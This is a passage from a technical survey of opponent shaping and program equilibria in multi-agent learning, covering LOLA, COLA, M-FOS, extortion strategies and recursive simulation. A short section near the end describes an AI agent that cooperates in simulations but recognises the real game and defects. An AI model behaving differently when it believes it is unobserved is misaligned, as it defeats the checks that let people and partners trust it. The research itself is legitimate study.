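LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. This does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be disastrous in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Chicken in which each driver scores −100 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86. Each drove straight to teach the other to swerve, without expecting the other to do the same, so they ended up in a commitment race.

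That failure depends partly on how LOLA calculates its update. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) also tested LOLA agents on Chicken and found that they crashed when they used the approximation above, which is accurate only for small steps. Agents that calculated the effect of the other agent's step exactly swerved, at least when they assumed large steps.

An obvious remedy is for Ann to assume that Bob uses LOLA too. But then he should assume that she uses this improved method, and so on. Higher-order LOLA writes out the regress. If $h_A^n$ and $h_B^n$ are the players' updates at order $n$, then

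$$h_A^{n+1} = \alpha\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B+h_B^n), \qquad h_B^{n+1} = \alpha\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A+h_A^n,\theta_B).$$

Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order agent against a LOLA agent. The second-order agent got −1.17 and the LOLA agent −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that LOLA agents get against each other. They took this as a sign that there would be no arms race towards higher orders.

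Willi and colleagues asked what happens if the orders go on without end. They call a pair of updates $f_A$ and $f_B$ consistent if

$$f_A = \alpha\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B+f_B), \qquad f_B = \alpha\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A+f_A,\theta_B)$$

for all values of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Each agent's assumption about the other's next step is then correct. They proved that if the higher-order updates settle down to a limit, and their gradients do too, the limit is consistent. They also disproved an earlier claim that a method called competitive gradient descent calculates this limit in a single formula. That method learns to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

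The limit may not exist, even in very simple games. In the Tandem game, Ann picks a number $x$ and Bob picks $y$. Her payoff is $2x-(x+y)^2$ and his is $2y-(x+y)^2$, so each wants a high number but both pay for a high total. With $\alpha = 1$, the update at order $n$ is

$$h^n = 2^{n+2} - 2(1+x+y)$$

for each player. Starting from $x=y=0$, a naive learner would raise its number by 2, a LOLA agent by 6, a second-order agent by 14 and a third-order agent by 30. At each order, Ann expects Bob to push harder, and she also expects him to back down more if she pushes harder still. With steps a tenth as large, the higher orders do become more and more consistent.

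Consistency brings its own difficulties. For $\alpha=1$, both of the following are consistent if the two players use the same one:

$$f = -2(x+y+1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f = -\tfrac12(x+y-2).$$

Naive learners can settle at any point where $x+y=1$, and each gets 0 there if $x=y$. Neither consistent update stays at such a point. The second moves the players to a total of 2 in one step and keeps them there, where each gets −2 if $x=y$. Agents that model each other correctly therefore also leave these resting points, which counts against researchers' earlier suspicion that LOLA leaves them because it models the other player incorrectly. The method in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* does preserve them, although it still assumes a naive opponent.

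Willi and colleagues' own method, COLA, avoids the endless recursion by training a neural network for each player to make the two sides of the consistency equations as close to equal as possible. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA agents that assumed large steps learned a noisier version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the highest possible total, while higher-order LOLA diverged. When the assumed steps were small, every method learned to defect, as expected from the threshold of 1/12 in the small example.

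COLA agents still look only one learning step ahead. They also need to know the other player's payoffs and exact strategy.

### Learning as a game of its own

Lu and colleagues took a different approach in Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS). They turned the whole learning process into a game, the learning meta-game, defined as follows:

- **State:** the strategies that both players used in the last episode.
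- **Move:** Ann's entire strategy for the next episode.
- **Step:** one episode of the repeated game, after which Bob learns by his own method.
- **Payoff:** what Ann earns in that episode.

A neural network, the meta-policy, chooses Ann's moves. If $\pi_\psi$ is the meta-policy and $f$ is Bob's learning method, the aim is to find the network weights $\psi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T} V_A(\theta_A^t,\theta_B^t), \qquad \theta_A^{t+1}\sim\pi_\psi(\theta_A^t,\theta_B^t), \quad \theta_B^{t+1}=f(\theta_A^t,\theta_B^t).$$

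Training works in three steps:

1. Give both players new random strategies.
2. Play 100 episodes, with Bob learning and the meta-policy choosing Ann's strategy each time.
3. Adjust the meta-policy according to Ann's total payoff, and start again.

The meta-policy learns by trial and error how Bob responds, so it does not need a formula for his learning. It can also take a loss in one episode if this leads to a larger gain fifty episodes later.

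The table shows the average payoff per round of the method in each row, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner becomes cooperative. It then alternates between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to preserve the learner's incentive to cooperate. The learner gets −2.14, less than the −2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting, because it updates in small steps and so always adapts a little late to M-FOS's switches.

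The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained each meta-policy both with reinforcement learning and with an evolutionary algorithm, and reported the better score. Only the meta-policy trained with the evolutionary algorithm exploited LOLA. With reinforcement learning, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which indicates ordinary cooperation.

If two self-interested developers each chose an agent from the table to deploy, both would choose M-FOS, because it is the best choice in every column. Their agents would then cooperate almost fully, which is an unexpectedly good outcome. But the M-FOS row combines results from several agents, because Lu and colleagues trained a separate meta-policy for each opponent. A developer who does not know which agent the other side will deploy has to choose one meta-policy in advance.

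In Chicken, the outcome depended on who could commit first. LOLA drove straight after its first update, and M-FOS, which had to begin with a random strategy, mostly swerved. M-FOS averaged −0.94, while LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first strategy as well, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main scores, LOLA's in self-play and M-FOS's against naive learners. They then entered the methods in a tournament with the common payoffs, where M-FOS averaged 3.88 against a naive learner's 1.08.

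### Two shapers

If Bob also uses M-FOS, both players learn from results, so neither has to calculate what the other thinks about its thinking, and the regress disappears. But they are then in the same position in the meta-game as two naive learners in the base game, and where they end up depends heavily on where they start.

Lu and colleagues dealt with this by changing the agent's opponents during training. An M-FOS agent at first faces only naive learners. The probability of facing one then falls slowly from 1 to 0, and in the remaining games the agent faces another M-FOS agent. The idea comes partly from the cognitive hierarchy model and partly from a procedure by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players start from a shared guess about how a rational player would act and adjust from there. After this training, two M-FOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat against each other, with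 an average score of −1.01.

The gradual transition seems essential. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners came second to last of nine methods when playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Agents trained on the gradual schedule cooperated almost fully after about 2.8 million training runs. The schedule is less reliable in the Coin Game, where only one of three attempts to reproduce the original result succeeded.

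Agents that can shape each other's learning will not necessarily cooperate. The training schedule selects one of the meta-game's many equilibria, but only if both developers use that schedule.

### Extortion

The strategies that M-FOS uses against weaker learners resemble a family that Press and Dyson (2012) identified in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. The paper shows that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

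Suppose Ann wants her average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Bob's. With the common payoffs, she can use the following rule:

| Last round (Ann, Bob) | Chance that Ann cooperates next | Change from her last move | Ann's gain over 1, minus three times Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
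| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, so if Ann has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 11/13, the change is −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it also averages zero, which means Ann's average gain is three times Bob's.

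Bob can still choose how large both gains are. If he always defects, both players get 1. If he cooperates at random in half the rounds, he averages 1.52 and Ann 2.56. If he always cooperates, he gets 1.91 and she gets 3.73. If Bob cares only about his own payoff and keeps making small improvements to his strategy, he will end up always cooperating, and Ann will get more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation.

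Naive learners respond to M-FOS too slowly to show whether it uses extortion, so Lu and colleagues gave it an opponent that sees its next strategy and takes a thousand learning steps towards the best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover extortion.

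Extortion and tit-for-tat both make it in the other player's interest to cooperate, but they differ in how much of the gain they give back. In Nisan's example, returning about half of Bob's cooperation is enough to make full cooperation his best choice. A shaper that maximises its own payoff has no reason to give a naive learner more than is needed to make it cooperate. It offers a more equal deal only if the other player will refuse a less equal one, or if its designers have given it a different aim.

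Changing the agent's objective does produce cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes an experiment in which M-FOS maximised the average payoff of both players and steered every opponent tested into full mutual cooperation. However, designers have to want this outcome, since it means giving up the extra payoff from extortion.

A player can also hold out against an extortioner, accepting a lower payoff in order to reduce the extortioner's, which may persuade the extortioner to ask for less. Some people do this. Of the learning algorithms that Lu and colleagues set against M-FOS, only M-FOS itself may have done so. But people do not always hold out. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate computer program earned more from human players than a generous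 one did, provided the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer.

Like Nisan's commitment, extortion fails when both players use it. If Ann and Bob both follow the rule in the table, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, so both gains are zero and both players get 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that a world full of M-FOS agents would be highly cooperative, because they cooperate with each other. That would require the agents to have learned when to stop extorting, which M-FOS agents trained only on naive learners had not learned.

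### Whether the meta-game is a further level

Demski had argued that replaying a repeated game only makes it longer, and that making the other player forget between replays does not help. M-FOS uses a very similar setup, in which Bob starts again from a random strategy after every 100 episodes while Ann's meta-policy keeps what it has learned.

Formally, Demski is right that this is one longer game. With a discount factor of 0.96, an episode lasts 25 rounds on average, so each run of 100 episodes is a game of about 2,500 rounds. "Play tit-for-tat until Bob cooperates reliably, then exploit him until he begins to stop" is an ordinary strategy for a game of that length. So is Bob's learning method, since it determines his next move from what has happened so far. Treating Ann's plan for 25 rounds as a single move, and the players' current strategies as a state, makes the problem easier for a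 computer to solve but creates no new possibilities.

The new element is that each reset erases what Bob has learned but not what Ann has learned. Ann wants to know how best to treat someone who is just beginning to learn, and each reset gives her another beginner to practise on. Bob never finds out that earlier versions of him learned to cooperate and were then exploited. He is committed to his learning method as a programmer in Core War is committed to a program, and Ann can look for the best reply to it.

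If Bob remembers too, Ann loses this advantage. If she uses the extortion rule in the table and Bob defects permanently, he loses 0.91 per round and she loses 2.73. If he knows that she also learns, he can shape her by defecting until she offers him more. Both players are then teaching and learning in one long repeated game, with the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Demski's claim holds in this case, where M-FOS needed a special training schedule to reach cooperation.

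Someone could also add a level by training a new agent against fixed M-FOS agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects that such an agent could learn to exploit them, and worries that protection against exploitation would depend on who can afford the most computing power. At each new level, as at the first, one side would learn across many runs while the other repeated the same method each time.

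Real AI systems can be in this position, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can restart it as often as they like and practise against it, and its developer may never know. An agent can practise without reading the other agent's parameters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, M-FOS had access to the opponent's exact strategy, but in the Coin Game it could observe only how the opponent played, and it still averaged 44 points to a standard learner's −25. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) later reported that language models can shape each other through interaction alone. An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent only once has no earlier runs to learn from, so it would have to rely on what it had learned from other opponents.

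## Agents that simulate each other, 2019 to 2026

An agent that has a working copy of its opponent can run the copy in the situation they both face and base its own move on the result, without needing to learn from earlier encounters. This works even when the opponent is a program that nobody can prove anything about, such as a large neural network.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an obvious rule is to run the other player's program and copy its move. If only Ann submits such a program and Bob knows this when he writes his own, he does best to cooperate, as in the three-step version of Howard's metagame. But if both submit the rule, Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on forever, so neither makes a move.

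### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

Oesterheld (2018) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* by adding one line to the program. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each copy draws a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.1. A run might go like this:

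1. Ann's program draws 0.62, so it runs Bob's.
2. The simulated copy of Bob's program draws 0.35, so it runs Ann's.
3. The simulated copy of Ann's program draws 0.04 and cooperates.
4. The simulated copy of Bob's program copies that move, and Ann's real program copies it in turn.

Bob's real program does the same with its own random numbers. Its run may be longer or shorter, but it also ends in cooperation. The average number of simulations in a run is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is nine here.

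To find out how small $\varepsilon$ must be, suppose Ann switches to a program that defects against Bob's with probability $q$. Bob's program defects only if it runs Ann's and that run ends in defection, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)q$. The simulated run and Ann's real run use separate random numbers, so the players' real moves are independent. With the common payoffs, Ann averages

$$3 + (3\varepsilon - 1)q - (1-\varepsilon)q^2.$$

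She cannot gain if $\varepsilon \le 1/3$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, she gains by defecting occasionally. For example, at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, defecting one time in six earns her 3.02. Defecting every time earns her $1 + 4\varepsilon$, which is more than 3 only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a looser limit of 2/3, for a version in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

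The limits of 1/3 and 1/2 match those for tit-for-tat in the repeated game, where the discount factor must be at least 2/3 to deter a single defection and 1/2 to deter permanent defection. Oesterheld compared his program to tit-for-tat for this reason. When the program cooperates at once, this corresponds to tit-for-tat's first round, when there is no earlier move to copy. Oesterheld also proved that programs built this way from other repeated-game strategies inherit those strategies' properties.

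Unlike CliqueBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with programs of quite different design. FairBot can easily prove that Oesterheld's program will cooperate if FairBot does, so by Löb's theorem the two cooperate. PrudentBot requires a proof that its partner defects against a constant defector. Oesterheld's program does so only with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so PrudentBot has to be changed slightly so that this probability is enough.

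Filan pointed out to Oesterheld that a small $\varepsilon$ makes the programs call each other many times needlessly. Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern, draw the number of levels at random and skip the calls.

The program is harder to extend to longer memories or more players. Because it bases its move on one simulated move, it cannot imitate grim trigger, which depends on the whole history. With three players, each copy would have to run two others, which would each run two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that this process ends with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 1/9 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

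Simulating just one of the other players, picked at random, keeps the process finite. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting. It can fail if the punishment has to target the player responsible, because a simulated defection may be a punishment for another player's defection.

### Watching one simulation together

Both problems disappear if the agents watch the same simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that takes both agents' code, simulates their interaction and shows both agents the result before they choose.

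A single simulation does not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have just watched it know that they are not being simulated themselves and that nobody will react to their moves, so they defect regardless of what they saw.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation before choosing too. The agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. Each attempt to start a simulation has some chance of failing, say 1 per cent, and a failure ends the chain. The agents at the deepest level then choose without seeing a simulation. The agents one level up see those moves and choose, and this continues up to the real agents, who see all the simulated moves. Only the real agents' moves earn payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

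This game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, which means that any pair of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both. Let $\delta$ be the probability that an attempt to start a simulation succeeds. The proof has two steps:

1. Count the deepest level as round one, the level above it as round two, and the real choice as the last round. In every round the players have seen all the earlier ones, as in a repeated game. Exactly $t$ simulations run with probability $\delta^t(1-\delta)$. That is also the probability that a repeated game lasts $t+1$ rounds if it continues after each round with probability $\delta$. Joint simulation is therefore a repeated game of uncertain length in which only the last round pays.
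2. Now suppose that every round pays. Round $t+1$ then counts whenever the game reaches it, which has probability $\delta^t$, instead of only when it is the last round, which has probability $\delta^t(1-\delta)$. The factor $1-\delta$ is the same for every round, so it changes only the scale of the payoffs.

After rescaling, player $i$'s expected payoff in either game is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a^t)\big],$$

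where $a^t$ is the pair of moves that the players make after seeing $t$ earlier pairs. These are the weights of an infinitely repeated game with discount factor $\delta$, so the discount factor is one minus the probability of failure.

The results for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also apply here. Grim trigger supports cooperation if $\delta \ge 1/2$, so the device can fail up to half the time. At that limit, it runs only one simulation on average. With tit-for-tat, it can fail up to a third of the time, the same limit as for $\varepsilon$ in Oesterheld's program.

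The folk theorem also holds here for any number of players, which again leaves too many equilibria. One agent could, for example, insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect few bad outcomes in practice, because people would have to agree to use the device and would do so only if they expected to gain. This offers little protection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where even the lopsided equilibria give both players more than the 1 they would get without the device.

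### Not knowing whether one is simulated

An agent about to choose knows how many simulations it has watched, but not how many levels are above it. Regardless of how many it has watched, the probability that it is $n$ levels below reality is $\delta^n(1-\delta)$. Its chance of being real is therefore $1-\delta$, or one in a hundred if the device fails 1 per cent of the time.

Suppose everyone else follows grim trigger and nobody has defected so far. If the agent defects and is real, it gets 5. If it is simulated, the agents one level up see the defection, everyone from there up defects, and the real agent it stands for gets 1. Cooperating leads to 3 in either case. The agent should cooperate if

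$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta,$$

which again gives $\delta \ge 1/2$.

Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own position. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember any earlier waking. The main rules conflict when someone can face exactly the same evidence more than once. Here only one level in a run has seen any given number of simulations, so two of the three main rules give the probabilities above. The third gives strange answers even in ordinary repeated games. The dispute would return if agents had to consent to each simulation before it ran, because they would not yet know how many levels lay below them.

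An agent cooperates here because its counterpart may see its move and respond. The argument therefore doesn't rely on similar agents choosing alike or on a controversial decision theory. It also doesn't require agents to care about what happens to them inside a simulation.

Kovarik and colleagues also let the failure probability vary with depth, as it might if a human operator had to pull a lever for each simulation and gradually lost patience. The game is still equivalent to a repeated game, but the rounds have different weights. If at most three simulations can run, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the four rounds have weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512.

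If agents know the maximum number of simulations, backward induction rules out cooperation, because an agent that has watched the maximum number, say three, knows that it is real. Any physical computer has some maximum, but a high one may matter little in practice. If each simulation has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of reaching 1,000 simulations is about 1 in 23,000, so a plan to defect only then has almost no expected value.

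### Separate simulations

Programs can achieve much the same without a joint device. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, each program receives a sequence of random numbers and finds the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the sequence begins 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.02 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three numbers come before 0.02, so the program treats the game as being in round four. It determines what happened in round three by running all the programs, including itself, on the sequence without its first number. Removing two numbers gives round two, and removing three gives round one, where the programs act without simulating anything.

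Each simulation would normally repeat the simulations of all earlier rounds, and the expected running time can be infinite even though the process is certain to end. Storing the results solves this, because with $n$ players there are only $n$ different simulations for each round.

If all the real programs receive the same random sequence, they simulate the same repeated game, and the folk theorem holds for any number of players. But they must all use the same source of random numbers and the same $\varepsilon$. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with different values of $\varepsilon$ still finish, but no longer correspond neatly to players of a repeated game. The players may also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, which is a problem if someone needs them for a legitimate purpose, such as choosing a password.

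Without a shared sequence, agents cannot achieve some outcomes. Suppose three pirates are dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who steals gets 14, but at most two can succeed, and the first pirate has priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can force a split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a thief.

Now suppose the first pirate's program uses one of its own random numbers to steal three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it with their own numbers, so each sees a theft three quarters of the time, independently of whether the first pirate is really stealing and of what the other program sees. If they respond to a theft by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by stealing, the first pirate averages 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10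 it would get by cooperating.

The paper proves that the pirates cannot fully cooperate, however elaborate their simulations, if their programs learn about each other only through simulation, have no shared random numbers and cannot punish by refusing to finish. A folk theorem holds without shared random numbers if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition if a lone defector gets 4, but not with the usual payoffs. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes are possible in general.

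### One-sided and costly simulation

If only one player simulates the other, no loop arises, and that player can run the other's program as often as it likes. Suppose Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and Bob either returns $4 or keeps everything. If Ann cannot simulate Bob, she sends nothing, because he would keep everything.

Now let Ann's program run Bob's once and send the money if he returns the $4 in that run. If Bob's program is greedy with probability $q$, he averages $(1-q)(2+4q)$ dollars. This is highest at $q = 1/4$, where he gets $2.25, so he still cheats a little. If her program runs his twice and requires a fair result both times, he averages

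$$(1-q)^2(2+4q) = 2 - 6q^2 + 4q^3,$$

which is highest at $q = 0$. Two independent runs are therefore enough to keep him honest.

Kovarik and colleagues had also studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and then makes the best reply to what it learns. We can apply this to the same example by supposing that a simulation reveals Bob's actual move and costs Ann $c$ dollars. If Bob were always fair, Ann would trust him without simulating, but then he would be greedy. For a cost below 75 cents, there is an equilibrium in which Ann simulates two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without simulating, while Bob is greedy with probability $c/3$. At a cost of 30 cents, Bob is greedy 10 per cent of the time, Ann averages $3.60 and Bob $2. Both do better than if Ann kept the money, although her keeping it is still an equilibrium.

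This kind of simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ann's best reply is to defect whatever she learns. Simulation helps there only if her program is committed to copying the move it simulates. Even then, any simulation cost, however small, breaks the exact equilibrium. If Bob submits Oesterheld's program, Ann does better with a program that always cooperates, since she still gets 3 and avoids the simulation cost. But Bob can then defect and get 5.

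### What present AI systems would need

Language models are easier to simulate than to prove things about. Oesterheld told Filan that a player may know the other side's prompt and which model will run it, but be unable to do much with the model's weights. A useful simulation, however, needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same information as the real agent. In a negotiation, providing that information could mean revealing the highest price the agent's owner would pay.

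A trusted third party could run the simulation and show the agents only the moves. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace the third party by letting the players run the simulation together, using a procedure that reveals nothing to anyone if one of them departs from it.

They also describe a case in which they are confident the method would work. Two donors each authorise a third party to give up to $100,000 to a charity on their behalf. Each submits a program that takes a list of simulated donations and outputs a new donation. The third party runs the recursive simulation and pays the amounts that the top-level programs output. The programs receive only numbers, which don't reveal whether a run is real or simulated. If the agents instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems for the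 simulations.

A simulator could in principle reproduce everything an AI agent receives, since it all arrives as bits, but this gets harder the more the agent interacts with the world, and failure has serious consequences. An agent that cooperates in every simulation but recognises the real game and defects gets a payoff of 5 every time against Oesterheld's program. An agent that only suspects it is in a simulation does not cause this problem, because the method relies on that suspicion.

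The amount of computation depends on how tempting it is to defect. If a lone defector gets $T$ instead of 5, grim trigger supports cooperation under joint simulation only if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{T-3}{2}.$$

The left side is the average number of simulations. With the common payoffs, an average of one is enough, but if the payoff for defecting alone were 203, the agents would need an average of 100. That many may be practical for a single choice between two actions, but for a task that takes an agent a whole day, every simulation would have to repeat the day's work for both agents.

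## Cooperation among agents trained with varied partners, 2024 to 2026

An agent that cannot simulate its partner must rely on what it learned from earlier partners, so its behaviour depends on who they were. M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other when they trained at first with naive learners, which were gradually replaced by other M-FOS agents, but it was unclear why this worked. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation that also covers LOLA.

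### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

The explanation concerns learning-aware agents, which play many games in a row with the same partner and can therefore notice how it learns. It has three steps:

1. The most profitable way to treat a naive learner is to extort it.
2. When two extortioners meet, each makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more.
3. A group that contains both naive learners and learning-aware agents supplies both pressures, and the learning-aware agents end up cooperating with each other.

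The second step is surprising, because two players who both demand three times the other's gain get only 1 each in the common Prisoner's Dilemma. But suppose Ann and Bob both use that extortion rule, and Ann begins to cooperate a tenth of the time after mutual defection. Bob's rule still holds her gain to a third of his, but any cooperation raises their combined payoff above 2, so both of them gain. Ann now averages 1.23 and Bob 1.70. If Bob then makes the same change, both average 1.73, so he also gains from his own change.

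The same change would only cost Ann money against someone who always defects. Learning-aware agents that begin by always defecting therefore have no reason to stop, unless their group also includes naive learners they can teach to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues tested each step in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 32 random seeds. Each agent's strategy consisted of five cooperation probabilities. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners even when they started out always defecting. When two trained extortioners played each other, both became cooperative. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting.

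LOLA fits this account because it simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's actual strategy. If LOLA simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner stays close to that strategy, so each agent is in effect training against another extortioner. If it simulates many steps, the learner moves far from that strategy, and both agents learn to extort and do badly. One LOLA agent trained with 20 simulated steps extorted a new naive learner.

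These tests used exact payoffs and visible strategies. For agents that see only moves, Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule called COALA-PG. Naive learners usually update on a batch of $B$ games played in parallel, so one move in one game shifts the update by only about $1/B$. But the shift changes how the learner plays in all $B$ of the next games. COALA-PG therefore credits a move in game $b$ with

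$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\Big),$$

where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's reward in the rest of that game and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is its reward in all later games of sequence $b'$. By their analysis, the M-FOS rule gives the current game too much weight. Recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, although nothing told them which kind of partner they had. The same networks trained with the M-FOS rule all ended up defecting.

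COALA-PG also worked in a game where two players pick apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each player would rather let the other clean the river, and either can briefly freeze the other. After mixed training, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained by the older methods. COALA-PG agents trained only with naive partners left more of the cleaning to those partners.

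Reproducing the mixed-group result has proved difficult. Meulemans and colleagues released no code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from the paper. Their version learned to exploit naive learners faster than the original. In mixed training, however, it scored 0.035 against the pass mark of 0.5 that Lee and colleagues had set.

### One network on two time scales

The three-step account needs two kinds of agent: naive learners that update often, and learning-aware agents that observe those updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single kind of agent can fill both roles.

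The agents are small recurrent networks that take the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma as input. In each round, a player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each consisting of five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The agents are not told whom they are facing and have to infer it from the moves.

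Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard reinforcement-learning method, A2C, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. For the rest they designed a method called predictive policy improvement. The network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to imagine the next 15 rounds, and then chooses action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

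$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(h,a)}.$$

Here $p$ is the network's prediction of its own move, $\hat{Q}$ is its estimate of the total payoff, and $\beta$ is 0.01. If one action's estimated payoff is 10 points higher than the other's, the odds of choosing it rise by about 11 per cent. The network then trains on the resulting games, so it learns to predict the improved play, and the cycle repeats.

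With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection:

- They removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only with each other.
- They kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start of a game which strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner.

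The second change destroyed cooperation, even though more information about a partner usually helped the programs that read each other's code. A likely reason is that an agent with labels can treat the two groups separately. It can play the best reply to each fixed strategy without learning to adapt during a game. The other learners then have no adaptation to shape, and they are effectively a group without naive partners.

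Weis and colleagues also built up the result in stages, using predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise a strategy during a game and switch to the best reply, with no change to its weights.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the payoffs.
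3. They took two such extortioners and trained them against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The weight updates reinforced this from game to game until both cooperated.

A2C produced a less stable version of the last two stages. Its extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, while the one trained by the new method earned 0.9, less than it would have earned under full cooperation. When two A2C extortioners played each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection.

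Within a game, the network adapts quickly to its partner in context, which makes it open to extortion. Over thousands of games, its weights slowly change towards behaviour that raises its payoff against adaptive partners, so it also becomes a shaper. Nobody had to define a learning meta-game, reset one player's memory or tell either agent how the other learns. The base game is an ordinary repeated game, and the two levels arise because the same network learns at two speeds.

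The fixed length of 100 rounds is a weakness, because backward induction could unravel cooperation between two learners that recognised each other. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a larger network that can count to 100 might behave differently.

### Agents that predict themselves

Most learning-aware methods assume that the partner is less sophisticated than the agent. Dropping that assumption leads to an endless regress of models within models. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to avoid building these layers one at a time.

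In their framework, Ann's hypotheses are about whole "universes", each of which specifies how she plays as well as how Bob does. She updates her beliefs after seeing his moves, and also after seeing her own. Her prediction that Bob will choose $b$ if she chooses $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\rho(b \mid h,a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h,a)\,\pi^B_\lambda(b \mid h),$$

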